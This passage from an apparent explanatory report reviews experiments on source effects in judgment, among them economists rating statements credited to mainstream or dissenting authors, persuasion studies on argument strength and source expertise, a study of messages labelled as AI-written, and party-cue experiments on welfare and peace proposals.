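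The second test compares specialists, whose research area was relevant to the statement, with everyone else. If economists update without bias, the source should affect specialists less, because people who know a subject well should depend less on who is speaking. The source effect was 0.23 standard deviations for specialists and 0.21 for the others. Removing the source lowered agreement by 0.34 in both groups. I estimate roughly from the standard errors that the specialists' source effect could be at most about a sixth smaller than the others'. This matches Huber's finding that highly cited reviewers reacted to names in the same way as little-cited ones.

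The test assumes that specialists were better able to judge the statements. That is doubtful for many of the statements, such as one about alarming signs that capitalism is unfair, because agreement depends partly on values. Specialists also probably know more about the sources and may have good reasons to trust one more than the other. That could make them react more strongly to the names, while their knowledge of the subject makes them react less strongly, leaving no overall difference from non-specialists. Javdani and Chang similarly explain how bias could produce equal effects, arguing that specialists' knowledge makes them rely less on the source while their stronger views make them more biased. Equal effects are therefore compatible with both bias and justified trust in a source.

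The researchers consider the third test perhaps the most important. They argue that if mainstream sources really are more credible, they should be more credible to readers of any political view. Since the less mainstream sources were often further to the left, bias should produce a larger drop in agreement among economists on the right. The table shows the change in agreement compared with a mainstream source, in standard deviations.

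| Economist's political orientation | Less mainstream source | No source |
|---|---|---|
| Far left | −0.05 | −0.33 |
| Left | −0.23 | −0.33 |
| Centre | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| Right | −0.32 | −0.34 |
| Far right | −0.36 | −0.39 |

Economists on the far left agreed with statements almost as much when the named source was less mainstream as when it was mainstream. Those on the far right agreed with statements from a less mainstream source only slightly more than with statements that had no source. The effect of removing the source didn't differ significantly between the groups. Javdani and Chang therefore attribute the effect of replacing the source mainly to ideology, and the effect of removing it mainly to authority.

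This is good evidence that the names worked partly as political labels, as party names do on policies. The results by research field also support this. Among macroeconomists, a less mainstream source lowered agreement by 0.33 standard deviations, more than the 0.20 drop from removing the source.

But the third test shows bias only if reasonable people must agree about which sources are credible. In the Bayesian model that Hahn, Harris and Corner used, the weight of a report depends on how reliable the listener thinks the source is. An economist who has concluded that Marxist economics is mostly wrong therefore has a reason to trust a Marxist less than a colleague who has concluded the opposite. One of them must be mistaken, and bias may have led to the mistake, but it would have affected how that economist formed an opinion of Marxist economics, which the experiment didn't observe.

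The researchers object that there is no neutral measure of the sources' credibility, so anyone who calls mainstream sources more credible is relying on their own position in the debate. This is a fair objection to assuming the economists were right. But without such a measure, we also can't know how much weight the sources deserved, so we can't show that the economists gave them too much.

### When criticism comes from an insider

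The main result might also reflect reasonable judgment by readers, because most of the statements criticized mainstream economics, and a criticism is more informative when it comes from someone who doesn't usually make it. For example, one statement by Rodrik described how training and incentives push economists to think alike. Some participants saw it credited to Anwar Shaikh, an economist at the New School for Social Research, which is known for dissenting from the mainstream.

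Suppose mainstream economists make such a criticism 60% of the time when it is justified and 20% of the time when it isn't. For dissenting economists, the figures are 90% and 70%. A reader who starts out thinking the criticism is 50% likely to be justified should raise that to 75% if Rodrik makes it, but only to 56% if Shaikh does. The dissenters in this example miss fewer justified criticisms but make far more unjustified ones. Young and de-Wit's model discounts biased endorsements for the same reason.

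Javdani and Chang argue that any alternative to their explanation must account for all the patterns together. One possible alternative is that economists disagree about who is reliable and judge statements partly by the names attached to them. This would explain the political differences, and it is compatible with equal effects among specialists and with unchanged confidence. Economists on the right might also think that dissenters make many unjustified criticisms, which would increase the effect among them. The data fit this alternative about as well as they fit bias. Both explanations could be correct, for different economists or for the same economist on different statements.

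### Statements with little to check

The statements were opinions with little supporting argument. Reinhart's statement included no figures on the gender gap and no examples of the hurdles. Participants had to rely on what they already knew or on the source, and in that situation it can be reasonable to give a name a lot of weight. The study therefore shows that economists deferred to sources when they had little to check. It doesn't test screening off, which concerns readers who know the argument.

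Personal experience may have reduced the effect for some participants. Crediting Reinhart's statement to Elson lowered men's agreement by about 0.18 points on the five-point scale but left women's unchanged. Women also agreed with the statement much more than men did when they saw Reinhart's name. Javdani and Chang suggest that women put ideology aside because the issue affects them personally. Women may also have known more about the hurdles, and so had less need to rely on the source. Across all the statements, the source effect was 0.24 standard deviations for men and 0.14 for women, so the difference was not limited to this statement.

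A short statement can also mean different things depending on who is credited with it. Participants saw either Smith or Marx credited with the view that the division of labour hinders innovation and makes people ignorant. A reader might take this as a warning about a useful practice if it came from Smith, but as part of a case against capitalism if it came from Marx. Someone who agreed with the statement under Smith's name and disagreed with it under Marx's would then have judged two different claims. This is less likely with a full argument because the author has to explain what follows from the claim.

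The researchers also considered whether participants skimmed statements from sources they trusted, since nothing depended on their answers. They found no difference in completion time between the mainstream and less mainstream conditions, but almost everyone who saw sources saw both kinds, so total survey time could hardly have differed. Results were also similar among people who took different amounts of time, which is more informative.

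### The same experiment with students

*Manufacturing ‘Economics’ Minds* (Javdani and Chang, 2025) reports the same experiment with 2,735 economics students in 10 countries. The students rated the 15 statements under the same three conditions and during the same months. The researchers recruited most of the students by asking departments to pass on an invitation, so they couldn't calculate a response rate.

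A less mainstream source lowered the students' agreement by 0.16 standard deviations, and removing the source lowered it by 0.34. Overall, 67% said people should judge an argument by its substance alone. The table compares students at each level with the professional economists.

| Group | Less mainstream source | No source | Endorsed substance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undergraduates | −0.09 | −0.28 | 55% |
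| Master's students | −0.09 | −0.27 | 62% |
| PhD students | −0.23 | −0.41 | 77% |
| Economists | −0.22 | −0.35 | 82% |

PhD students were more likely than other students to endorse judging statements by substance alone, but the sources also influenced them more. Javdani and Chang propose that years of training strengthen students' attachment to the mainstream, and that students with other views tend to leave. PhD students may also know more about the sources, since an undergraduate who has never heard of Rodrik or Shaikh has less reason to react to their names. The survey compared different students at one time instead of following the same students through their degrees, so it can't separate these explanations.

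Political differences were clearest among PhD students. A less mainstream source lowered agreement by 0.19 standard deviations on the far left and 0.62 on the far right, although the far-right estimate has a margin of error of about 0.2. Among undergraduates, the effect was small in every political group.

The same researchers ran the student study with the same statements, so it is not an independent replication. The three statements for which replacing the source made no clear difference among economists showed no clear difference among students either. These exceptions are therefore unlikely to be due to chance, which suggests that the effect depends on the particular statement and pair of sources. Among economists, the effect ranged from no clear effect on those three statements to about half a standard deviation on one that attacked the methods of mainstream economics. A different set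 of 15 statements might therefore give a noticeably different average, however many people rated them.

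## Argument strength and source expertise in persuasion experiments

The economists' statements contained hardly any argument, so Javdani and Chang couldn't test whether a good argument reduces the influence of its source. Psychologists who study persuasion have varied both argument strength and source expertise. In *Personal Involvement as a Determinant of Argument-Based Persuasion*, Petty, Cacioppo and Goldman (1981) gave students strong or weak arguments for a proposal, attributed to an expert or inexpert source, and varied whether the proposal would affect them. The arguments mattered more to students the proposal would affect, and the source mattered more to the others.

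### A proposal for compulsory final exams

The researchers told 145 undergraduates at the University of Missouri that the university's new chancellor wanted ideas for policy changes, and asked them to rate the broadcast quality of recorded policy statements. Each student listened over headphones to a man arguing that students should have to pass a comprehensive exam in their major before graduating.

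The researchers told half the students that the changes would begin the following year, and told the rest that they would begin in ten years, long after these students had left. They also told half the students that the recording drew on a report by a class at a local high school, and told the others that the report came from the Carnegie Commission on Higher Education, chaired by a Princeton professor.

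The strong and weak versions were the same length and each contained eight arguments. The strong version used statistics to argue, for example, that such exams had reversed a decline in test scores at other universities. The weak version relied more on opinions and anecdotes, such as one about a friend of the author's who had taken such an exam and now had a prestigious academic job.

The table shows the students' attitudes to the exam on a standardized scale, where 1 is roughly one standard deviation.

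| Exam would begin | Arguments | Carnegie Commission | High school class | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next year | Strong | 0.64 | 0.61 | 0.03 |
| Next year | Weak | −0.38 | −0.58 | 0.20 |
| In ten years | Strong | 0.40 | −0.12 | 0.52 |
| In ten years | Weak | 0.25 | −0.64 | 0.89 |

For an exam starting the next year, the argument effect averaged 1.1 and the source effect 0.1. For an exam starting in ten years, the argument effect averaged 0.3 and the source effect 0.7. A separate group of 18 students who heard no message averaged −0.18. Only the two groups that heard strong arguments for an exam the next year were significantly more favourable than this group.

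The change in the argument effect is fairly clear (p < 0.02), but the change in the source effect barely reached statistical significance. Each cell had about 18 students. By a rough calculation, the source effect among students facing the exam has a margin of error of about 0.45, so the source could still have mattered a good deal to them.

The students also rated how qualified the speaker was, on a scale from 1 to 11. The Carnegie Commission averaged 6.8 and the high school class 5.7. But the speaker averaged 7.6 when he gave strong arguments and 4.9 when he gave weak ones, so the arguments affected his apparent expertise more than the description of the source did. Tešić and Hahn likewise found that explanations made speakers seem more reliable. Asking people about an author's credibility after they have read the text therefore partly measures their opinion of the text.

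Students facing the exam remembered no more of the arguments than the others did, and students who remembered more were no more likely to agree. Apparently both groups took in the arguments, but those with something at stake thought harder about how good the arguments were.

It is sensible to check an argument more carefully, and so rely less on its source, when its conclusion will affect you. Students with nothing at stake also had good reason to trust the Carnegie Commission more than a high school class. The students facing the exam may have been the ones who were mistaken, if anyone was. Those who heard the strong arguments found them about as persuasive from the high school class as from the commission, even though they couldn't verify the statistics. Hahn and colleagues' energy drink experiment, with its spam email, raised the same puzzle.

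### Two theories of when sources matter

In *The Elaboration Likelihood Model of Persuasion*, Petty and Cacioppo describe the many conflicting results on persuasion that researchers had published by the 1980s. Their model explains why a source's credibility matters a great deal in some experiments and hardly at all in others. "Elaboration" is their term for thinking about an issue and the arguments about it. People who do a lot of it follow the central route to persuasion, in which the quality of the arguments matters most. People who do little follow the peripheral route and rely on cues such as the speaker's expertise or other people's approval.

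The two routes are the ends of a continuum, as O'Keefe explains in *Argumentation studies and dual-process models of persuasion*. People think more when the issue affects them or when they enjoy thinking, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. Distraction makes it harder to evaluate arguments, and knowledge of the subject makes it easier.

Shelly Chaiken developed a similar theory, the heuristic-systematic model. In systematic processing, people evaluate the arguments. In heuristic processing, they apply a simple rule, such as that experts are usually right. Rules like this save effort but are less reliable, so Chaiken predicted that people would use them more when little depends on being right.

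*Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing and the Use of Source Versus Message Cues in Persuasion* (Chaiken, 1980) tested the idea with 183 students at the University of Massachusetts. They read an interview with a university administrator who either praised or insulted undergraduates. He then gave two or six arguments, either for sleeping much less than eight hours a night or for dividing the academic year into three terms. Some students expected to discuss his topic at a later session, and the rest expected to discuss a different one. The table shows how much his likability and the number of arguments increased opinion change on a 15-point scale.

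| Students | Likable instead of unlikable | Six arguments instead of two |
|---|---|---|
| Expected to discuss the topic | 0.6 | 1.7 |
| Expected to discuss another topic | 1.4 | 0.8 |

The pattern fits the theory, but the evidence is weak. The communicator's likability had a significant effect only on students who expected to discuss a different topic from his, and the number of arguments only on those who expected to discuss the same topic. That doesn't establish that the two groups differed, and Chaiken's direct tests of the difference were not significant (p = 0.24 and 0.25).

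About ten days later, she had callers phone the students for what seemed to be an unrelated opinion survey. Students who had read the likable administrator's interview and expected to discuss another topic had lost over a third of their initial opinion change. Those who had expected to discuss his topic had kept most or all of theirs.

In her second experiment, 80 students at the University of Toronto read either five arguments from an unlikable administrator or one from a likable administrator. When the proposed change was several years away, the likable administrator's single argument moved opinion more, by 4.7 points compared with 2.2. When the change was closer, the five arguments moved opinion slightly more, by 3.7 points compared with 2.8. This time the difference between the groups was significant.

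Petty and colleagues pointed out that the number of arguments can itself be a shortcut, because someone can be impressed by six arguments without evaluating any of them. They therefore used eight arguments in both versions of their message. Likability also differs from expertise, although Chaiken's students rated the likable administrator as more expert too.

Petty, Cacioppo and Schumann later tested fame instead of expertise. In *Central and Peripheral Routes to Advertising Effectiveness*, they showed undergraduates a magazine advertisement with strong or weak arguments, endorsed by either famous athletes or ordinary people. The endorsers again had less influence on readers who were more involved with the product, and the arguments had more. An athlete's fame is poor evidence about most products, so the endorsers' influence is harder to explain as reasonable deference than trust in the Carnegie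 Commission is.

The theories differ on whether one kind of processing replaces the other. In the elaboration likelihood model, cues lose influence as people think more about the arguments. In the heuristic-systematic model, according to O'Keefe, both processes can operate together, and their effects can add up or interact. The second view fits peer review better. Huber's reviewers had agreed to evaluate a manuscript in detail, yet Vernon Smith's name still strongly affected their verdicts.

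Neither theory implies that relying on a source is irrational. O'Keefe argues that people have limited time and that it would not be sensible to think as hard about choosing a candy bar as about choosing a career. He thinks it can be rational to trust an expert without checking whether the trust is justified in the particular case.

Some critics doubt that there are two processes. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* describes a rival theory, the unimodel, in which people treat both sources and arguments as evidence and use whatever is easy to process when they don't want to make an effort. In the exam experiment, a student could understand "Carnegie Commission" in seconds but had to follow a whole recording to judge the arguments. An experimenter could distinguish the theories by pairing a long, complicated account of the author's record with a one-sentence argument. If the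 unimodel is right, readers who make little effort should rely on the argument.

### How a source can influence readers

Readers can use a source's expertise as a shortcut, adopting an expert's conclusion without weighing the arguments. They can also treat expertise as evidence and combine it with the arguments. Finally, expertise can make them read less closely because they trust the author, or more closely because they think an expert deserves more attention. The invented ratings below, from 0 to 100, show what each effect would look like on its own.

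| Role of the source | Strong argument, expert | Strong argument, novice | Weak argument, expert | Weak argument, novice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut | 60 | 45 | 60 | 45 |
| Evidence | 80 | 65 | 45 | 40 |
| Readers check experts less | 55 | 70 | 45 | 30 |
| Readers check experts more | 70 | 55 | 30 | 45 |

If readers use the source only as a shortcut, naming an expert as the source adds 15 points to either text, and argument quality makes no difference. If they treat the source as evidence, both source and argument matter, and the expert adds more to the strong argument, as in the earlier calculations for flawed arguments and unreliable sources.

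If readers scrutinize a text less when it is attributed to an expert, the rating gap between the strong and weak texts shrinks from 40 points under the novice's name to 10 under the expert's. If they scrutinize it more, the gap grows from 10 points to 40, and the expert's name lowers the weak text's rating. In both cases, the average effect of the source across the two texts is zero.

Real readers probably combine these responses. Someone who trusts experts and also checks them less would rate both texts higher under the expert's name, with a larger increase for the weak text. This happened among the students who heard that the exam was ten years away. Attributing the text to the Carnegie Commission raised ratings of the weak version by 0.89 and of the strong version by 0.52, though the difference between those increases could easily be due to chance.

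The theories are hard to refute because they allow a source to play any of these roles. Simply Psychology lists this flexibility among the main criticisms of the elaboration likelihood model. Researchers can test the theories more strictly by stating beforehand how closely they expect people to read and which pattern should follow.

### What makes an argument strong

Petty and colleagues chose their strong arguments from a set that had mostly prompted favourable thoughts in a pretest, and their weak arguments from a set that had mostly prompted counterarguments. A "strong" argument was therefore one that persuaded people who thought about it, but it was not necessarily well reasoned.

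O'Keefe considers this indefensible as a definition of argument quality. In a 1990 passage quoted in *A Normative And Empirical Approach To Petty And Cacioppo's 'Strong' And 'Weak' Arguments* (2002), he compared the finding that strong arguments persuade careful readers to the finding that bachelors are unmarried. If careful readers had not preferred the strong arguments, the researchers could have said that those arguments weren't strong.

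The criticism applies to only part of the exam experiment. The definition makes it nearly certain that careful listeners will prefer the strong version. But the predictions that people would listen more carefully to a proposal that affects them, and that the source would then matter less, could still have failed. The definition is a bigger problem for testing whether readers prefer good reasoning to famous names, because an argument may do well in a pretest only because people like its conclusion.

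O'Keefe thought that the strong arguments looked better by ordinary standards, and *A Normative And Empirical Approach* supports his view. Two judges examined 18 of the arguments that Petty and Cacioppo used, asking critical questions such as whether something else could explain a rise in grades. About 25% of the answers about the weak arguments were unfavorable, compared with 3% for the strong ones.

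However, the arguments also differed in how desirable the consequences they described were. One strong argument was that the exam would lead to higher starting salaries, while one weak argument was that it would make students more anxious. Areni and Lutz (1988), in *The role of argument quality in the elaboration likelihood model*, separated the probability that a proposal will have an effect from the desirability of that effect. Their participants noticed a difference between the strong and weak arguments only in desirability. *The Importance and Use of Normative Criteria to Manipulate Argument Quality* (2020) reports that some weak arguments in published studies describe such undesirable consequences that they work as arguments against the proposal. Part of the argument effect in the exam experiment may therefore reflect what students wanted rather than their ability to recognize bad reasoning.

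One alternative is to plant flaws in otherwise identical arguments. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* also describes an experiment in which 60 Dutch students read about three benefits of a proposed final exam. For example, they read that grades had risen at a university after it introduced the exam. In the weak version, the university had also replaced all its lectures with tutorials over the same period, which could explain the rise. The flaws made no significant difference to the students' attitudes, even among students the exam would affect. Of the 302 thoughts the students wrote down, only two mentioned a flaw.

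With 15 students reading each version, the experiment could have missed a moderate effect on attitudes. But the thoughts they wrote down suggest that hardly anyone noticed the flaws, just as reviewers found few of the errors researchers had planted in manuscripts. By contrast, Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken varied probability and desirability separately in *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model* and found that stronger support for a proposal's desirability made texts more persuasive.

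Experimenters can also ask specialists to rate the arguments without seeing who wrote them. This gives a standard that doesn't depend on the readers under study, although specialists may disagree or favour arguments for their own views. Planted flaws and expert ratings work well together, because the experimenter knows what is wrong with the weak text and the specialists can confirm that the flaw matters. A pretest with careful readers is still useful to check whether anyone notices the flaw. Texts about AI safety would need the same checks.

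### Larger bodies of evidence

*The Effects of Source Credibility in the Presence or Absence of Prior Attitudes* (Kumkale, Albarracín and Seignourel, 2010) combined 53 data sets with a total of 4,502 participants. Messages from credible sources were more persuasive than messages from sources with little credibility, by 0.35 or 0.42 standard deviations, depending on the statistical model. With a difference of that size, the average person who received a message from the credible source would agree with it more strongly than about 65% of those who received it from the less credible one. When the researchers measured attitudes again, about two weeks later on average, the difference had fallen to a little over 0.2 standard deviations.

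The effect was largest among people who had no opinion on the topic and knew relatively little about it.

| Participants | Source effect at once | Source effect later |
|---|---|---|
| No prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| No prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.46 | 0.29 |
| Prior attitude, low or moderate knowledge | 0.33 | 0.19 |
| Prior attitude, high knowledge | 0.24 | 0.16 |

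Knowledge made a significant difference only among people without a prior attitude. The rows come from different studies on different topics, and the researchers often had to judge from the topic what participants already knew or believed, so other differences between the studies could explain part of the pattern. Kumkale and colleagues also left out studies in which participants didn't see the supposedly credible source as more credible. Their averages therefore cover only differences in credibility that participants noticed, and less obvious differences would probably have smaller effects.

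A 2015 meta-analysis of 134 effects broadly supported the elaboration likelihood model as a whole, according to Simply Psychology. Direct replications have been less favourable. In 2016, the Many Labs 3 collaboration repeated a 1983 experiment in which people who enjoyed thinking (those high in "need for cognition") had responded more to the difference between strong and weak arguments. FORRT's *Effects of need for cognition on message evaluation, recall, and persuasion* reports that the 2,365 participants found strong arguments clearly more compelling, but there was no reliable sign that this depended on need for cognition.

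Petty and two colleagues then revised the procedure and obtained the original pattern. Ebersole, Alaei and colleagues (2017), in *Observe, Hypothesize, Test, Repeat*, tried the revised procedure at nine sites with 1,219 participants. They found a much smaller version of the pattern and couldn't confirm that the revised procedure worked better than the earlier one. These replications support the prediction that some people respond more to argument quality than others do. They didn't vary the source, so they don't show how well the exam study's result for source expertise would replicate.

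FORRT's *Believe Me, I Have No Idea What I'm Talking About* reports a replication with 1,018 participants that tested whether experts persuade more when they express uncertainty and non-experts when they express certainty. The results did not support this claim. Expressing certainty made experts more persuasive by 0.28 standard deviations and had a small, non-significant positive effect for non-experts.

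### Messages labelled as written by AI

Some source labels have little effect even when readers notice them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans a message supporting one of four policies, such as allowing colleges to pay student athletes. GPT-4o wrote every message. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written theirs, told others that a human policy expert had, and gave the rest no information about the author.

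Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after reading the message. Support rose by 9.7 points on average. The rise was 1.0 point smaller with the AI label than with the human label (95% confidence interval, 2.9 points smaller to 0.8 points larger). The AI label and no label differed by only 0.1 points. The labels also made no significant difference to how accurate participants thought the message was or whether they would share it.

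Inattention can't explain this result, because 95% of those who saw the AI label and 89% of those who saw the human label believed it. Nor can firm opinions, because the researchers chose policies on which most people had weak views, where Kumkale and colleagues' results would lead us to expect a larger source effect. But both labels described an expert, so the experiment didn't compare an expert with a novice. Neither label mentioned a political party. The messages also cited evidence and expert endorsements, so readers could trust the cited experts regardless of who they thought had written the message.

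The result doesn't rule out a modest penalty, since the confidence interval extends to a loss of 2.9 points, almost a third of the message's total effect. Older participants responded about 3 points less favourably to the AI label than to the human one. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded people who hadn't believed the label, the overall gap grew to 1.8 points and came close to significance, although this exclusion could have made the groups less comparable. The experiment took place in July 2024, and the researchers expected reactions to change as people became more familiar with AI.

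## The same policy credited to opposing parties

Unlike Gallegos and colleagues, some researchers have used political labels. They described one policy to voters, credited it to different parties and measured how much support for it changed. Supporters of the two parties usually react in opposite directions, so a difference in prestige between the parties can't explain the effect. *Party Over Policy* (Cohen, 2003), the best-known of these experiments, found that students supported almost any welfare policy their own party backed. Later experiments with larger samples found that party labels matter less than this and that voters also respond to a policy's content.

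### Cohen's welfare policies

Cohen recruited 48 liberal and 31 conservative students with strong views on welfare and told them the study was about memory. They read an invented newspaper report on a state welfare proposal. The generous version paid a family with one child almost $800 a month for up to eight years and included full medical insurance, food stamps, job training and college tuition. The strict version paid $250 a month for at most 18 months, with partial medical insurance and none of the other benefits. Almost no real American programme was as generous as the first version or as strict as the second.

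The report also stated that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported the policy, or the reverse. The students then rated their own support from 1 to 7.

| Students | Policy | Own party in favour | Other party in favour | Source effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liberal | Generous | 5.22 | 3.75 | 1.47 |
| Liberal | Strict | 5.70 | 2.55 | 3.15 |
| Conservative | Generous | 6.13 | 2.38 | 3.75 |
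| Conservative | Strict | 4.86 | 3.00 | 1.86 |

The party label changed support by about 2.6 points on average. Averaged over the labels, liberals preferred the generous policy by about 0.4 points and conservatives by about 0.3, so the policy's content did not divide them as their politics would suggest.

Cohen overstated his results when he concluded that the label had reduced the effect of content to nothing. When Republicans were in favour, both liberal and conservative students rated the generous policy about 1.2 points higher than the strict one. When Democrats were in favour, they rated the strict policy about 0.7 points higher, although that difference could be chance. The students therefore noticed what was in the policy and gave a party more credit for supporting something out of character. This can be sensible, for the same reason that criticism of mainstream economics is more informative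 when it comes from a mainstream economist.

Cohen's second study, of 54 liberal students, added a group that saw no party label. This group preferred the generous welfare policy to the strict one, by 4.75 to 3.31. The other students preferred a strict policy backed by Democrats to a generous one backed by Republicans, by 5.00 to 3.20. Students who considered themselves knowledgeable about welfare followed the party label as much as the rest did, but the groups were so small that the study could have detected only a large difference.

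In both studies, the report also quoted politicians from each party, and the quotations changed with the label, so some students may have responded to the politicians' arguments rather than to the politicians' party. Cohen therefore gave another 29 liberals the generous policy either with no label or with only the percentages showing that Democrats opposed it. Democratic opposition lowered support from 5.20 to 4.07, so the label had an effect even without the quotations.

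Another possibility was that liberals who saw Democrats backing $250 a month assumed that Republicans wanted to pay even less. To rule this out, Cohen showed conservative students both policies side by side. Without labels, they preferred the strict policy, by 4.71 to 3.00. When Republicans backed the generous policy and Democrats the strict one, they preferred the generous policy, by 5.00 to 3.57. This comparison used only 28 students. Those who saw labels reported reading as carefully as the others and remembered about as many details, so they don't seem to have relied on the label instead of reading carefully.

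### What the students thought had influenced them

Cohen asked the students in his first study to rate, from 1 to 7, how much various factors had contributed to their opinion. They rated the details of the policy at 5.7 and their own philosophy of government at 5.9, but the beliefs of the typical Democrat or Republican at only 3.3. In the later studies, students who had seen a party label did not rate the parties' influence significantly higher than students who had seen none did.

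The fourth study suggests how they could be so mistaken. Cohen gave 49 liberal students a report on a programme of job training and guaranteed work for people on welfare. Average support was 4.97 when the report mentioned no party and 3.67 when it mentioned that Democrats opposed the programme and Republicans supported it. The students also wrote editorials that they believed would help inform public policy. When the report mentioned no party, 76% wrote in favour of the programme, but when it included the parties' positions, 71% wrote against it.

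In their editorials, 54% of the students who knew that Democrats opposed the programme portrayed it mainly as harsh, for example as a source of menial jobs, compared with only 16% of those who saw no label. The students who knew the Democrats' position may have been right that they had judged the details, but the label had affected how they understood those details.

Participants saw more party influence in other people than in themselves. They rated the influence of party lawmakers at 3.4 for themselves, 5.2 for the average Democrat at their university and 5.6 for the average Republican. A reader who accuses others of following prominent names could also be underestimating how much those names influence their own judgment.

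### A larger replication

*Rapid Assimilation* (Smith, Ratliff and Nosek, 2012) repeated the side-by-side comparison online with much larger samples. Participants read about a generous and a strict welfare plan, each proposed by a different party, and rated their preference from −3 (strongly prefer the strict plan) to 3 (strongly prefer the generous plan).

| Participants | Own party proposed the generous plan | Own party proposed the strict plan |
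|---|---|---|
| Democrats, first study | 1.48 | 0.91 |
| Republicans, first study | −0.49 | −1.06 |
| Democrats, second study | 1.45 | 1.12 |
| Republicans, second study | −0.89 | −1.79 |

The first study had 732 participants and the second had 621, including independents. The labels did not significantly affect independents' preferences. Among partisans, the label changed the average preference by 0.3 to 0.9 points but never reversed it, whereas it had reversed the preference of Cohen's students. Democrats preferred the generous plan and Republicans the strict one, regardless of the label. In the first study, the gap between Democrats and Republicans was about 2 points, more than three times the effect of the label.

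The effect may have been smaller because Cohen had selected students with strong political views, while Smith and colleagues accepted anyone who identified with a party. A report that 95% of a party's representatives support a plan is also stronger evidence of the party's position than a report that the party proposed it. But Cohen's small samples made his estimates imprecise, and the larger study is a better guide to how partisans in general respond.

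The label's effect was no smaller when participants in the second study rated the plans again about five days later, without a reminder of who had proposed which.

About 40% of these participants said party had not influenced them at all, and only 2% said it had influenced them a great deal. Smith and colleagues found that the label's effect stayed the same when they adjusted for these reports, and concluded that the reports were unrelated to how much the label had really influenced people. That adjustment is a weak test of whether people know how strongly they react. To find out, we would have to compare the label's effect among those who admitted being influenced with its effect among those who denied it.

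### What a voter can infer from a party label

Voters rarely know everything a policy will do, and a party's support can help them predict the rest. Suppose Democrats support 80% of the programmes that would serve liberal aims and 20% of those that wouldn't. A liberal reads a vague description of a programme and thinks there is a 50% chance that it would serve those aims. That estimate should rise to 80% if Democrats support the programme and fall to 20% if they oppose it, a source effect of 60 points. If a detailed description had already made the reader 95% sure, the estimates would be 99% and 83%, a source effect of only 16 points.

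Cohen's job training study fits this account well. The report left open how good the jobs would be, so Democratic opposition gave a liberal reason to suspect that they would be bad. The welfare policies are harder to explain this way because the reports listed payments and time limits. A liberal who gave the strict policy a 10% chance of serving liberal aims would reach even odds only if Democrats were nine times as likely to support a policy that served those aims as one that didn't. But support from 95% of House Democrats might be evidence that strong, since the representatives could know about costs or effects that the report left out. Cohen's experiments therefore don't rule out reasonable inference as an explanation.

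If voters use party labels to fill gaps in what they know about a policy, the labels should matter less when voters know more. In *Elite Influence on Public Opinion in an Informed Electorate*, Bullock (2011) compared the effects of policy details and party positions in two experiments. When people had a fair amount of information about a policy, its content influenced them at least as much as the parties' positions did. Such comparisons depend on how different the policies are, as Cohen acknowledged when he suggested that liberals might reject a Democratic plan to abolish all welfare.

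LSE (2019) describes an experiment that added information about a policy's consequences. Democratic participants supported whichever tax their party supported, sales or income, until they learned that sales taxes are regressive, meaning that they take a larger share of poorer people's income. Party labels also had less influence on a policy whose ideological direction was obvious.

In *Estimating the causal effects of cognitive effort and policy information*, Tappin and Mckay (2026) separated the effects of the two in two large experiments with American adults. Information about the policy weakened the influence of party labels, but getting people to think harder did not. This is a problem for the view, drawn from the elaboration theories of persuasion, that people follow a label mainly because they aren't thinking enough. The result fits the idea that they lack facts, as does the careful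 reading that Cohen's students reported.

People who use policy details may be looking for clues about which position suits their social group rather than judging the policy on its merits, as NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* points out in a summary of the research. A Democrat who learns that a tax is regressive might turn against it out of concern for the poor, or because Democrats are supposed to oppose regressive taxes.

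### A president on both sides of an issue

Donald Trump had publicly taken both conservative and liberal positions on a range of policies, so Barber and Pope (2018), in *Does Party Trump Ideology?*, could attach his name to either kind of position using statements he had really made. Huber and colleagues also used real attributions.

Many conservatives followed Trump to clearly liberal positions as well as conservative ones. If they had treated his support only as a sign that a policy was conservative, they should not have followed him to the liberal ones. The people most likely to follow him in both directions were strong Republicans, people who approved of Trump, self-described conservatives and people who knew little about politics. Barber and Pope concluded that group loyalty influences opinion more than ideological principles do.

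Of the experiments on American parties, this one is the strongest evidence against the reasonable reading, because the label couldn't have made a plainly liberal policy conservative. Someone who knows little about an issue might still think that a president they trust must have had a good reason to depart from his party's usual position. That explanation is less convincing for people with settled conservative views, who should at least have reacted differently to the two kinds of position. *Does issue importance attenuate partisan cue-taking?* suggests that people follow party cues less on issues that matter to them, so these results may not extend to their firmest opinions.

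### Arguments against a leader's position

Voters who follow their leaders might still listen to arguments for the other side. Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023), in *Partisans' receptivity to persuasive messaging is undiminished by countervailing party leader cues*, tested this with 24 policy issues and 48 messages containing arguments and evidence. The study varied whether American partisans read a message and whether they learned that their own party's leader, Trump or Joe Biden, took the opposite position.

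Suppose that support for a policy starts at 50 out of 100, that a leader's opposition lowers it by 8 points, and that a good argument in favour raises it by 5. People who receive both should end up at 47 if they treat them as separate evidence, but at 42 if loyalty makes them dismiss the argument. The question is whether the leader's position reduces the argument's effect.

Learning the party leader's position changed people's attitudes, but Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023) found no sign that it made the arguments meaningfully less persuasive. Rand explains in *Have we become too partisan to be swayed* that people combined the leader's position and the arguments as separate pieces of evidence, and that this pattern held across issues and demographic groups. Brailey and Kelly (2024) reproduced the main results in *A Robustness Reproduction of Tappin, Berinsky and Rand (2023)* and found that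 they held up under several further checks. Their reanalysis of the original experiment makes an error in the analysis less likely, but it doesn't show that new participants would respond in the same way.

This is good evidence against the idea that party loyalty stops people from listening. But the leaders' positions were presented separately from the arguments, so the experiment did not test whether people would dismiss an argument because an opponent had written it. The leaders' positions might also have had more influence if they had come with the supporting arguments that partisan media usually provide.

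### A peace plan credited to the other side

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) varied the supposed author of a peace plan in the first of three studies in *Reactive Devaluation Of An "Israeli" Vs. "Palestinian" Peace Proposal*. They showed Israeli Jews an actual plan written by Israelis. Those who believed it came from the Palestinians rated it less favourably than those who believed it came from their own government. Psychologists call this reactive devaluation, valuing a proposal less because an opponent made it.

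In the second study, Israeli Jews and Israeli Arabs both rated a Palestinian plan lower when the researchers attributed it to the other side. Prestige can't explain this, because if both groups had considered the same side's negotiators more distinguished, both should have preferred the plan when it was attributed to that side. The source effect depended on the relationship between the reader and the supposed author.

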